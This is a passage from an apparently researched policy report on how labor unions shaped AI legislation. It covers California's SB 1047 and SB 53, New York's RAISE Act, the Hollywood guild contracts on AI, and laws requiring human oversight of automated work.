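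SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about either problem. The Verge thought the union and the women's groups that also wrote to Newsom saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition. That seems right, but the union could still have been sincere. People who have seen an AI company's product misused against them have some reason to doubt the company's promises about worse dangers.

On September 24 more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures published their own letter to the governor. The signatories included Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. They told Newsom "We voted for you" and thanked him for signing two laws on digital replicas the week before, but argued that SB 1047 was different because it was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill,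 Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024).

This is some of the clearest evidence that union leaders will support a catastrophic-risk measure for its own sake, because Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland already had the laws their members needed when they asked for it.

Newsom had told the newspaper that his decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, a famous actor might have swayed him, but he vetoed the bill five days after the letter appeared.

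He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He refused to accept "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a passage the California Legislature's *SB 53* quotes. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

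Newsom's second objection resembles the reasoning behind workplace AI rules, but he did not turn out to be keen on those either.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's findings.

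SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish their safety plans and follow them. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty to be able to shut a model down, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its checks on customers of computing clusters. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement too.

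The penalties shrank as well. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the final analysis senators received. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. It would be negligible for OpenAI or Google, though either might still dislike the publicity.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves, large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. This partly answers Leicht's worry about developers keeping their best models in-house, because officials learn something about those models. However, the summaries are confidential, and the state has no power to stop the work.

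The whistleblower protections survived, but their coverage narrowed from "an employee" in an earlier version to "a covered employee" in the final one, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company, and a worker who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees.

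Suppose an engineer who works on a model's speed learns that the model has helped a tester design a pathogen. If her employer has broken SB 53, California's general whistleblower law already protects her when she tells the state. If the employer has broken no law, SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because managing that risk isn't her job. A contractor would have a similar problem. SB 53 also leaves union representatives and journalists off its list of people a worker may report to.

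### Which unions took a position

In June 2024 SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, was the only union registered in support of SB 1047. It was one of 39 supporters, most of them AI safety groups and small technology companies. Other unions joined over the summer. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors named five unions in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Three of the five later registered in support of SB 53.

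| Union body | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU | Supported, registered by June | Registered in support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Supported by September | Registered in support |
| Iron Workers | Supported by September | Registered in support |
| SAG-AFTRA | Supported, wrote to the governor | Not on the list |
| United Food and Commercial Workers | Supported by September | Not on the list |

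Neither analysis lists any union as a registered opponent. The Teamsters and the unions for nurses, teachers and screenwriters are not listed as supporters either, although some of them may have been content to let the state federation speak for them.

The Iron Workers are a construction union whose members put up the steel for data centers. Most building trades leaders fight anything that might slow that work, yet the Iron Workers supported SB 1047, a strict safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed, and then supported its weaker successor. This is only one union, and its support for SB 1047 came before the biggest construction contracts, but it suggests that the building trades may be willing to support testing rules as well as tolerate them.

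Supporting a bill can mean no more than sending a letter. In California, a bill's sponsor is the group that proposes it and organizes the campaign for it. None of SB 53's three sponsors was a union. Unions sponsored bills on other subjects instead. SAG-AFTRA announced in March 2025 that it was sponsoring AB 412, a bill to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The state labor federation sponsored SB 7, a bill on employers' automated decisions, and tried again in 2026 with SB 947.

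SB 947 also shows that a union's own bill can divide the legislature. Four Republican senators voted against it in committee in spring 2026, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026). All four had voted for SB 53 when it passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025. SB 53 was milder at that point because the Assembly had not yet added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Even so, the votes fit Leicht's warning that Republicans may accept a safety bill and reject a labor one. Three of SB 53's 48 registered supporters were unions, but the four senators do not seem to have seen it as a labor bill.

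### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as passed by legislators in June 2025, would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to weaken it with amendments that made it much more like SB 53.

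The final law drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is tougher than California's law on some points. Developers must report most safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Its sponsors left whistleblower protection to New York's general labor law, which already covers any employee or independent contractor who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The engineer in the earlier example would therefore probably be safer in New York than in California.

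Assembly member Alex Bores and safety groups led the campaign for New York's frontier AI law, and unions seem to have had only a small part in it. New York's unions were more involved in the LOADinG Act of 2024, which regulates state agencies' use of automated decision systems and protects public employees from losing their jobs to them. If New York could pass a law much like California's without a prominent union campaign, unions were probably not essential to passing one.

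### Whether the unions changed the outcome

Union support can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, because both bills had it and SB 1047, if anything, had more. Newsom also didn't sign everything labor wanted in 2025, since he vetoed SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53. He did help unions on some AI issues, as the digital replica laws show. Those laws may have made SB 1047 easier to veto, because he had already given the actors what they wanted most.

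Several other things changed between the two bills. The duties became much lighter, the governor now had a report from experts he had chosen, and industry objected less. In June 2024, 19 business groups registered against SB 1047 and two more opposed it unless Wiener amended it. By September 2025, only eight were registered against SB 53. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote in a support letter that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". In *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly told KQED that publishing its approach to risk was something the company "actually already does".

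Anthropic's endorsement can't fully explain the different outcomes either, since the company had cautiously favored SB 1047 by the end. SB 53's lighter duties look more important. They account for much of the drop in opposition, and the governor may have wanted them too. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, an SB 53 sponsor, told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. If his office asked for the removal of audits, that was probably one of his conditions for signing.

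The influence of the experts' report is harder to assess. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking this kind of evidence, and SB 53 follows the report closely. But he commissioned the report himself, so it may have given him a respectable reason to sign a bill that was mild enough for him to accept anyway.

Unions could still have helped in ways that don't show up in a comparison of the two vetoes and signatures. California Democrats rely on unions for money and volunteers, so a legislator under pressure from technology companies might have found it easier to vote for a safety bill that the labor federation supported. The timing doesn't suggest that union support was decisive for SB 1047. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, before any union except SEIU was on the June list, and SAG-AFTRA wrote only after the legislature had finished. Union support could have been decisive for SB 53, but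 the Assembly passed the final version with only seven votes against.

Accounts from the people involved could settle much of this. Legislators could say whether a call from a union changed their vote, and Newsom's staff could say which amendments he insisted on and who argued against them. The whistleblower section would be the best place to look, because unions know more about retaliation than most safety groups do. If the federation fought to keep protection for all employees and lost, it cared about the bill but had limited influence. If nobody in the federation objected to narrowing that protection, its support may not have gone much beyond a letter.

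On the evidence so far, union support for the California bills was sincere and probably somewhat useful, but it did not get the governor to accept duties that most of the industry opposed.

### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress could override all these state laws. Unions have fairly consistently opposed federal pre-emption. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters objected to the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill, and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute helped lead the 2026 letter asking Congress to let states go further than federal law.

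A harder test came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would stop states for three years from enforcing laws on AI development. In return, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

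Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might be tempted by that trade. It would freeze SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither requires audits, and safety campaigners have failed to win regular audits of the leading developers in either state. Unions would gain much less, because an audit for dangerous capabilities doesn't help a worker fired by software. A better version of the draft could therefore split safety campaigners from unions.

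Tech Times names labor unions and consumer advocates among the opponents of the bipartisan draft to preempt state AI laws for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

Neither movement opposes all pre-emption. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the state labor federation supported the bill with that clause included. Unions seem to dislike weak federal laws that block stronger state ones.

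The Laborers and Boilermakers welcomed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, but the AI Now Institute objects in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) that the act overrides "the few levers" that state, local and tribal authorities have to hold large technology companies accountable. Opponents protested at House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries's office in Brooklyn on November 30, 2026, the day before the House gave the act final approval.

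The act is mainly about energy permits. AI Now's other complaints are about data center expansion, weak protection for electricity customers and what it calls a bailout of the industry. The act therefore appears to pre-empt state powers over energy projects and data centers, not state laws on how developers test their models, such as SB 53. If so, the construction unions supported pre-emption that brings their members work, but did not break with the rest of labor over state AI laws.

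## What did the Hollywood strikes win, and has it limited AI?

SAG-AFTRA had more experience of fighting over AI than almost any other union when it lobbied Newsom on SB 1047, because its members had been on strike the year before. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike first, on May 2, 2023, for 148 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA members easily ratify new contract to end 148-day strike* (2023). SAG-AFTRA's actors joined in mid-July and struck for 118 days, LAist reported. Both unions struck against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services together.

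### How AI became a strike issue

AI got into the writers' demands partly because one of their negotiators, the screenwriter John August, also runs a small software company. In 2022 two people showed him an early OpenAI model writing film scenes. The scenes were terrible, but the pair were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract, and nobody knew who would get credit for such a script, so August alerted the guild. In *My history with AI*, August (2023) recalls that when an AI proposal came before the negotiating committee that November, just after ChatGPT came out, some members wondered if it was too early.

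The WGA wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting scripts, to stop studios from treating AI output as source material, and to keep members' scripts out of AI training. The studios rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings about new technology, according to the WGA's own list of proposals and responses. They also told the negotiators they didn't want to limit their future use of AI. That answer probably did as much as the technology to turn a minor proposal into a reason to strike. *Union Negotiations and Generative AI* (MacKaron, 2023) lists AI as one of the actors' four main issues, alongside pay, residuals (payments when a studio reuses their work) and self-taped auditions. Fortune (2023) reported that AI was the hardest-fought of the four by the end.

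The Hollywood guilds forced the studios to give way because they had leverage that few other unions have. They represent most of the writers and actors the studios depend on, and they bargain with all the big companies at once, so no studio could settle early and take its rivals' business. The strikes nearly stopped production in Los Angeles. An insurance company could withstand a strike by its clerks much more easily, since hardly any of its staff would belong to a union.

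Timing also helped the writers, whose contract happened to expire five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI still couldn't write a usable script. The studios were therefore giving up savings they couldn't yet make. The studios wanted to put off bargaining over AI until the 2026 talks (Fortune, 2023), and a union that waits until the software can do the job will have to concede much more to get the same clause.

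### What the 2023 contracts require

The writers' contract protects them mostly through definitions. Pay and credit depend on who wrote the "literary material", and nothing that AI generates can count as that. Suppose a studio has a chatbot draft a thriller and hires a writer to fix it. The studio could otherwise pay the lower fee for a rewrite, but under this clause the writer counts as the first writer and gets paid accordingly. According to the Writers Guild of America East, a studio must also tell writers if material it gives them comes from AI, and it can't require them to use AI, though they may choose to if the studio agrees.

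These rules remove much of a studio's financial reason to generate a first draft with AI. They don't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers if AI makes each one faster. The same contract's minimum staffing rules for television writers' rooms probably do more to prevent that.

The actors' contract is mainly about consent and pay. If a studio scans an actor and uses the digital replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have played, it needs the actor's consent and must pay for the days the actor would have worked. The rules on synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that don't copy any identifiable actor, were much weaker. A producer only had to notify the union and bargain.

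Many actors thought this was too little. AI was the main source of dissent during the ratification vote, and only 78 percent of those voting approved the deal, compared with 99 percent of writers voting on theirs.

Neither union stopped studios from training AI on its members' work. The writers' contract lets a studio train on scripts it owns, but preserves the guild's right to argue that this is illegal. Film writers are in a weak position because the studios usually own the copyright. In a December 2024 letter, the guild urged the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, to stop AI developers from taking writers' work.

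In November 2025 both guilds also filed a court brief supporting the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on the publisher's material. An appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters in September 2026 but distinguished that tool from generative AI (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The writers' main question, whether companies can train generative AI on their work without permission, is still open.

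### From contracts into law and video games

A contract protects only the people who work under it, so the actors also wanted laws. Newsom signed two California laws on digital replicas shortly before he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2602 extends the consent rule to nonunion work. It voids a contract term that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the term doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. AB 1836 requires consent from a dead performer's estate. In October 2025 Newsom also signed SB 683, which lets courts order people to take down unauthorized replicas while a case is pending, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*.

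The federal NO FAKES bill would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. OpenAI has endorsed it, although it opposed SB 1047. That makes sense, because a replica law restricts a few uses of a model but doesn't limit what developers can train.

According to *Actors Reach Accord on AI*, the 2023 actors' deal also left out video games, where SAG-AFTRA had already authorized a strike. Game performers were on strike, mainly over AI, from July 2024 to June 2025, nearly three times as long as the film actors. They won consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and the right to suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company can't use a striking actor's replica to generate new lines. The game companies could probably hold out longer because games take years to make and it is easier to hire nonunion voice actors.

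### What changed in the 2026 renewals

Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and neither union struck. The writers reached a deal on April 4 after three weeks, and the actors announced theirs on May 2.

The writers' new contract keeps their 2023 AI protections and makes one addition. A company that licenses their scripts to train a commercial generative AI system must now notify the guild in writing. The company doesn't have to pay the writers, but the guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to them, according to the WGA's summary of the contract.

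TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks* gives two reasons for this modest result. The guild had decided that the 2023 rules mostly still worked, and its demands on licensing stalled after a $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI collapsed. The studios used the collapse to argue that licensing wasn't yet a serious source of revenue. They had similarly said in 2023 that it was too soon to bargain over AI.

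The writers' bigger problem was their health plan, which had lost $122 million over 2023 and 2024. They got $321 million in new funding, including $280 million in contributions from the companies. In return, the studios got what they most wanted, a contract of four years instead of three. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* suggests that the guild gave up stronger AI terms for the health money. TheWrap's account, which draws on interviews with the negotiators, fits better with the guild having given up the extra year for that money, with AI a low priority.

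The actors won much more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) compares several of the new terms with the old ones.

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from film footage, without a scan | Coverage unclear | Same protections as scanned replicas |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
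| Replicas the studio didn't create itself | Pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with arbitration and damages |
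| Licensing performances for AI training | No specific duty to notify | Notice and discussion, but no guaranteed pay |

The licensing clause applies only when a studio gets paid by an unaffiliated company that is training a commercial AI system for the public. A studio that trained its own private model on old films would not have to tell the union.

### The fight over synthetic performers

The union had wanted a much simpler rule, a "Tilly tax" that would have made a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one. It was named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told an AFL-CIO summit in March, according to Fortune. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources said the tax was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still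 hypothetical.

Instead, the studios declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to show this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica helps the union because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can, and an actor gets paid for the replica. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's lost pay.

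However, the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so its deterrent effect is hard to predict. Suppose a part would pay an actor $50,000 and a synthetic would cost $5,000. A $50,000 tax would make the synthetic more expensive than the actor. Under the actual contract, a studio that expected a one-in-four chance of losing $100,000 in arbitration would have an expected cost of $25,000, so the synthetic would still be cheaper. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the uncertainty itself will deter companies. He also expects the process to take about a month, which could disrupt a shooting schedule.

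The contract may have another gap. Its definition of a synthetic excludes any character voiced by a real person, so a studio could perhaps hire one voice actor, generate the face and body, and avoid the test.

### How members voted and what they objected to

The writers approved their contract on April 24 with 90.4 percent of 4,738 votes (TheWrap, *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*, 2026). In 2023, 8,525 had voted. The main complaint was that members will pay higher health care premiums and have to earn more to qualify for coverage. Marc Guggenheim, a television writer, said the guild had relied on the threat of a strike for at least 20 years and "we obviously didn't have that this year" (Low, *The WGA Deal's 'Cruelest Cut'*, 2026). Television writing jobs had fallen by 1,319 from 2023 to 2024.

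Others did object to the AI terms. The Ankler's *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn't* (2026) accused the guild of putting off the problem for a second time. The guild's own office staff in Los Angeles were on strike against it during the vote, and their demands included AI protections.

The actors ratified their deal on June 4 with 91.42 percent in favor and turnout of 19.25 percent, half that of 2023, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only about 18 percent of eligible members voted for it, but fewer than 2 percent voted against, compared with about 8 percent in 2023. Critics inside the union said the test for synthetics was too vague and four years was too long when AI was changing so fast. If studios start using synthetics widely, the union can bargain and go to arbitration, but it can't strike over the issue until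 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) replies that the union agreed to the extra year only after the employers made it worthwhile.

The critics have a point about the length. Four years before the contract took effect, ChatGPT did not exist.

Two other agreements followed the same pattern. The directors' union, the DGA, renewed its rule that a person must do its members' work and added a provision giving directors control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). In October, SAG-AFTRA members ratified four-year television animation contracts (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

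### Whether the clauses bind

The best evidence that the writers' rules work comes from the guild itself. Under the 2023 contract, it has met separately with each major studio to ask about AI. Written By, the guild's magazine, reported no evidence of studios using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI drafts.

That is encouraging, but the contract may not be the main reason. AI scripts were poor for much of the period, and a studio can't be sure it owns the copyright to something a machine wrote. A studio that broke the rule would also have little reason to mention it at a meeting. The clause will get a harder test now that models write far better than they did in 2023. It also couldn't prevent the loss of television writing jobs, which came mostly from studios making fewer shows.

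The actors' new test for synthetics applies only from July 2026. It will remain uncertain until an arbitrator decides what "significant additional value" means in a real case.

One dispute has already shown a weakness in consent rules. In 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a labor board charge against Llama Productions over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the original actor, had agreed to the replica, but the union objected on behalf of other performers who could have been paid to imitate him. A consent rule gives the person being copied a veto and a fee, but it doesn't protect actors who lose work to the copy. If a few stars license their replicas cheaply, other actors could lose a lot of work without anyone breaking the rule.

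### How far this reaches frontier AI

These contracts govern only what studios do with AI. The writers' demand for a ban on training came closest to addressing model development, but the studios refused it. Even this ban would have bound only the studios. OpenAI has not signed the writers' contract, and AI developers have often collected scripts without asking the studios.

The contracts give some support to the idea that job rules can weaken demand for AI, since studios save less on AI drafts and replicas when they still have to pay writers and actors. But film and television are a small market for companies that sell AI to nearly every industry, so lost sales there would hardly affect what those companies spend on training.

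The strikes mattered more for their effect on the unions. SAG-AFTRA came out of them with negotiators who understood AI and members whom politicians wanted to please. It also kept clashing with AI developers. In October 2025 it criticized OpenAI over Sora 2, a video generator that could use copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, telling its members that "Opt-out isn't consent". Later that month OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union and the actor Bryan Cranston, promising stronger protection for people who had not agreed to let Sora copy them. The union had no contract with OpenAI covering Sora, and won this promise through publicity and the threat of legislation.

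That experience doesn't automatically make a union support catastrophic-risk measures. The Writers Guild went through a longer strike in 2023 and has lobbied hard on AI since. Its eastern branch has endorsed bills to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on, to label AI content and to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Yet the writers are not listed as supporters of either California safety bill. The actors' leaders seem to have chosen to support such measures, which the strike made possible but did not require.

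Crabtree-Ireland told the AFL-CIO summit that bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. He was right about the speed, at least compared with Congress. But both unions have signed contracts that run until 2030, so if AI changes their industry before then, they will have to put more of their effort into legislation.

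## Do laws requiring a human in charge slow autonomous AI?

The Hollywood contracts made AI drafts and digital replicas less profitable because studios still had to pay people. Unions have since asked legislators for human-in-the-loop mandates, which could make AI less profitable in other industries too. Some of these laws require a person to be present while a machine works. Others allow only licensed professionals to do the work, require a person to make certain decisions, or give customers the right to talk to a human.

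How much a mandate slows automation depends mostly on how much human time it requires. Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and software that can do the job costs $20,000. Replacing the worker saves $80,000. If the law requires a person for a tenth of the original hours, the employer still saves $70,000 and will probably automate. The saving disappears only when the law requires a person for 80 percent of the hours, or 95 percent if the software's price drops to $5,000. Mandates that require only occasional human attention therefore slow automation less as AI gets cheaper.

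### A person on board

A two-person train crew is close to the 100 percent case. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 rule requires at least two crew members on most trains, usually an engineer and a conductor. Some small railroads may keep their existing one-person operations, and others can apply for an exception if they show it would be safe. The agency can fine railroads that break the rule. Train crew unions had lobbied for such a rule for years.

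The industry sued, but a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule, finding that the agency had reasonably justified it on safety grounds, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. But an agency can repeal its own rule, so the unions also want a statute. Their best chance came after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, but Congress failed to pass the resulting rail safety bill, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Investigators blamed an overheated wheel bearing, and the train already had three people aboard, so the accident was weak evidence for requiring at least two.

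Federal regulations similarly require at least two pilots on airline flights, and the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, campaigns against any move toward single-pilot flights.

These rules remove nearly all the wage savings from automation, though a railroad might still automate to save fuel or run trains closer together. How much the rules have slowed automation is less clear. The technology exists, since the mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, but those trains run on a remote private line. Most American freight trains already had two-person crews under union contracts before 2024, so the rule mainly stops railroads from negotiating away the second crew member.

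### Work reserved for licensed people

Nurses have campaigned for a mandate based on licensing. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). It also bars them from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Otherwise, a hospital could replace a nurse with a cheaper aide who follows a chatbot's instructions.

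The union had wanted a stricter law. California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) summarizes the March version of the bill as banning AI from "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment". Hospitals opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) argued that AI helps clinicians detect cancer early and notice when patients are getting worse. Legislators then softened the bill, as CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows. One version required that a professional "exercises" independent judgment before approving a clinical decision based on AI. The final law only requires a hospital to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" that judgment. A hospital could arguably meet this requirement even if its nurses had far too many alerts to read.

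Enforcement is also fairly weak. State medical boards can discipline a physician who breaks the rules. Otherwise, a licensing board can seek a court order if the violation amounts to practicing without a license. The new hospital rules carry no fines of their own.

Teachers' unions won simpler laws. AB 2148, which the California Federation of Teachers co-sponsored, began with broad limits on classroom technology, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). Legislators worried about how schools would carry out those limits, so they cut the bill down to a definition, under which a public school employee, or a contractor performing services in a public school, must now be "a natural person". SB 928 does much the same for teaching staff at California State University.

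Neither AB 1979 nor AB 2148 limits how much work one licensed person may cover with AI's help. A district could comply with AB 2148 by having one teacher supervise 100 students using AI tutors, if its union contract and other laws allowed it. Staffing ratios do limit how much work one person may cover. Under a 1999 law that the California Nurses Association also sponsored, the state requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. The 1999 law probably protects more nursing jobs from AI than AB 1979 does.

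### The No Robo Bosses bills

California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is the best-known American attempt to reserve decisions for people. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and the state labor federation sponsored it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' report *SB 7* lists more than 20 union bodies in support, including the Teamsters, nurses and firefighters. SB 53, which passed in the same month, had three union bodies in support. Seventy organizations, mostly business groups, registered opposition to SB 7.

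The bill covered software that produces scores, classifications or recommendations about people. An employer could not rely solely on such software to discipline or fire someone, or to deactivate a gig worker's account. If the employer relied primarily on it, a human reviewer had to examine the output along with other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers also had to warn workers before introducing these systems and keep a list of those in use. Before passing the bill, the Assembly removed provisions that would have let workers appeal decisions, correct errors in their data and sue.

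Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. He objected to requiring businesses to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools", and thought the bill's limit on using customer ratings would stop employers from rewarding good workers. He also wanted to first see how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

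Labor leaders from several states responded in February 2026 by warning Newsom that his decisions on AI bills would affect whether they supported him for president (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*). On September 30, he signed a revised bill, SB 947, and some of the other bills unions had pushed for. This is better evidence of union influence than anything in the history of SB 53, although the revisions also addressed most of his objections.

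| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days for a new system | None |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Firing or discipline based mainly on software | A person reviews the output and other relevant information | A person must corroborate the output, or the employer may not use it |
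| Worker's data | A copy of the past 12 months, once a year | A description of the data used, on request |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows it used such a system |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 takes effect in July 2027. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. A union can waive it in a contract that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way, which gives unions something to bargain with.

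SB 947's duty to corroborate is stronger than anything in SB 7. When McNerney introduced the bill, it called for "independent verification", according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, but the final text lets the reviewer rely on the same data the software used. If a warehouse system flags a worker as idle because her scanner was broken, a reviewer who checks only the scanner log will confirm the mistake.

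SB 947 will do little to slow automation. An employer can still replace its whole claims department with software, as long as a person checks any dismissals the software recommends. A company that spent an hour reviewing each of 1,000 dismissals a year would use about half of one full-time employee's hours. Most of labor's other wins that day concern information and surveillance. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists SB 951, which requires employers to disclose more about layoffs caused by AI, and AB 1883, which bans AI that tries to read workers' emotions. AB 1331 started as a broader limit on workplace surveillance and ended as a ban on AI surveillance in bathrooms.

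Even so, the country has few other protections like these. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that until now there had been "literally no rules of the road" for employers that monitor and manage workers with software (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

### The right to ask for a person

Under AB 1609, the amount of human work depends on how many customers ask for a human agent. When a Californian asks for one during business hours, a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must make a "good faith effort" to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union with many call center members, sponsored the bill, and Newsom signed it on September 28. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) lists penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation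 and $10,000 for later ones. Only public prosecutors can bring a case.

Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur, the bill's author, originally wanted a five-minute limit. Lobbyists asked for an hour, he told Government Technology.

Business groups expected the bill to cost them money. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned of "significant operational and compliance costs". The basic claim is plausible, though lobbyists have an incentive to exaggerate such costs. If a company gets 10,000 queries a day, and each costs $6 with a human agent or 50 cents with a chatbot, using only chatbots would save $55,000 a day. If 3,000 customers then ask for a person, the saving falls to $37,000. If the chatbot improves and only 500 ask, the saving rises to $52,000.

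The mandate therefore protects jobs only while customers dislike the chatbot. Even then, it may not protect American jobs, because the agent can be a contractor and does not have to work in California or even the United States.

### Whether people check the machine

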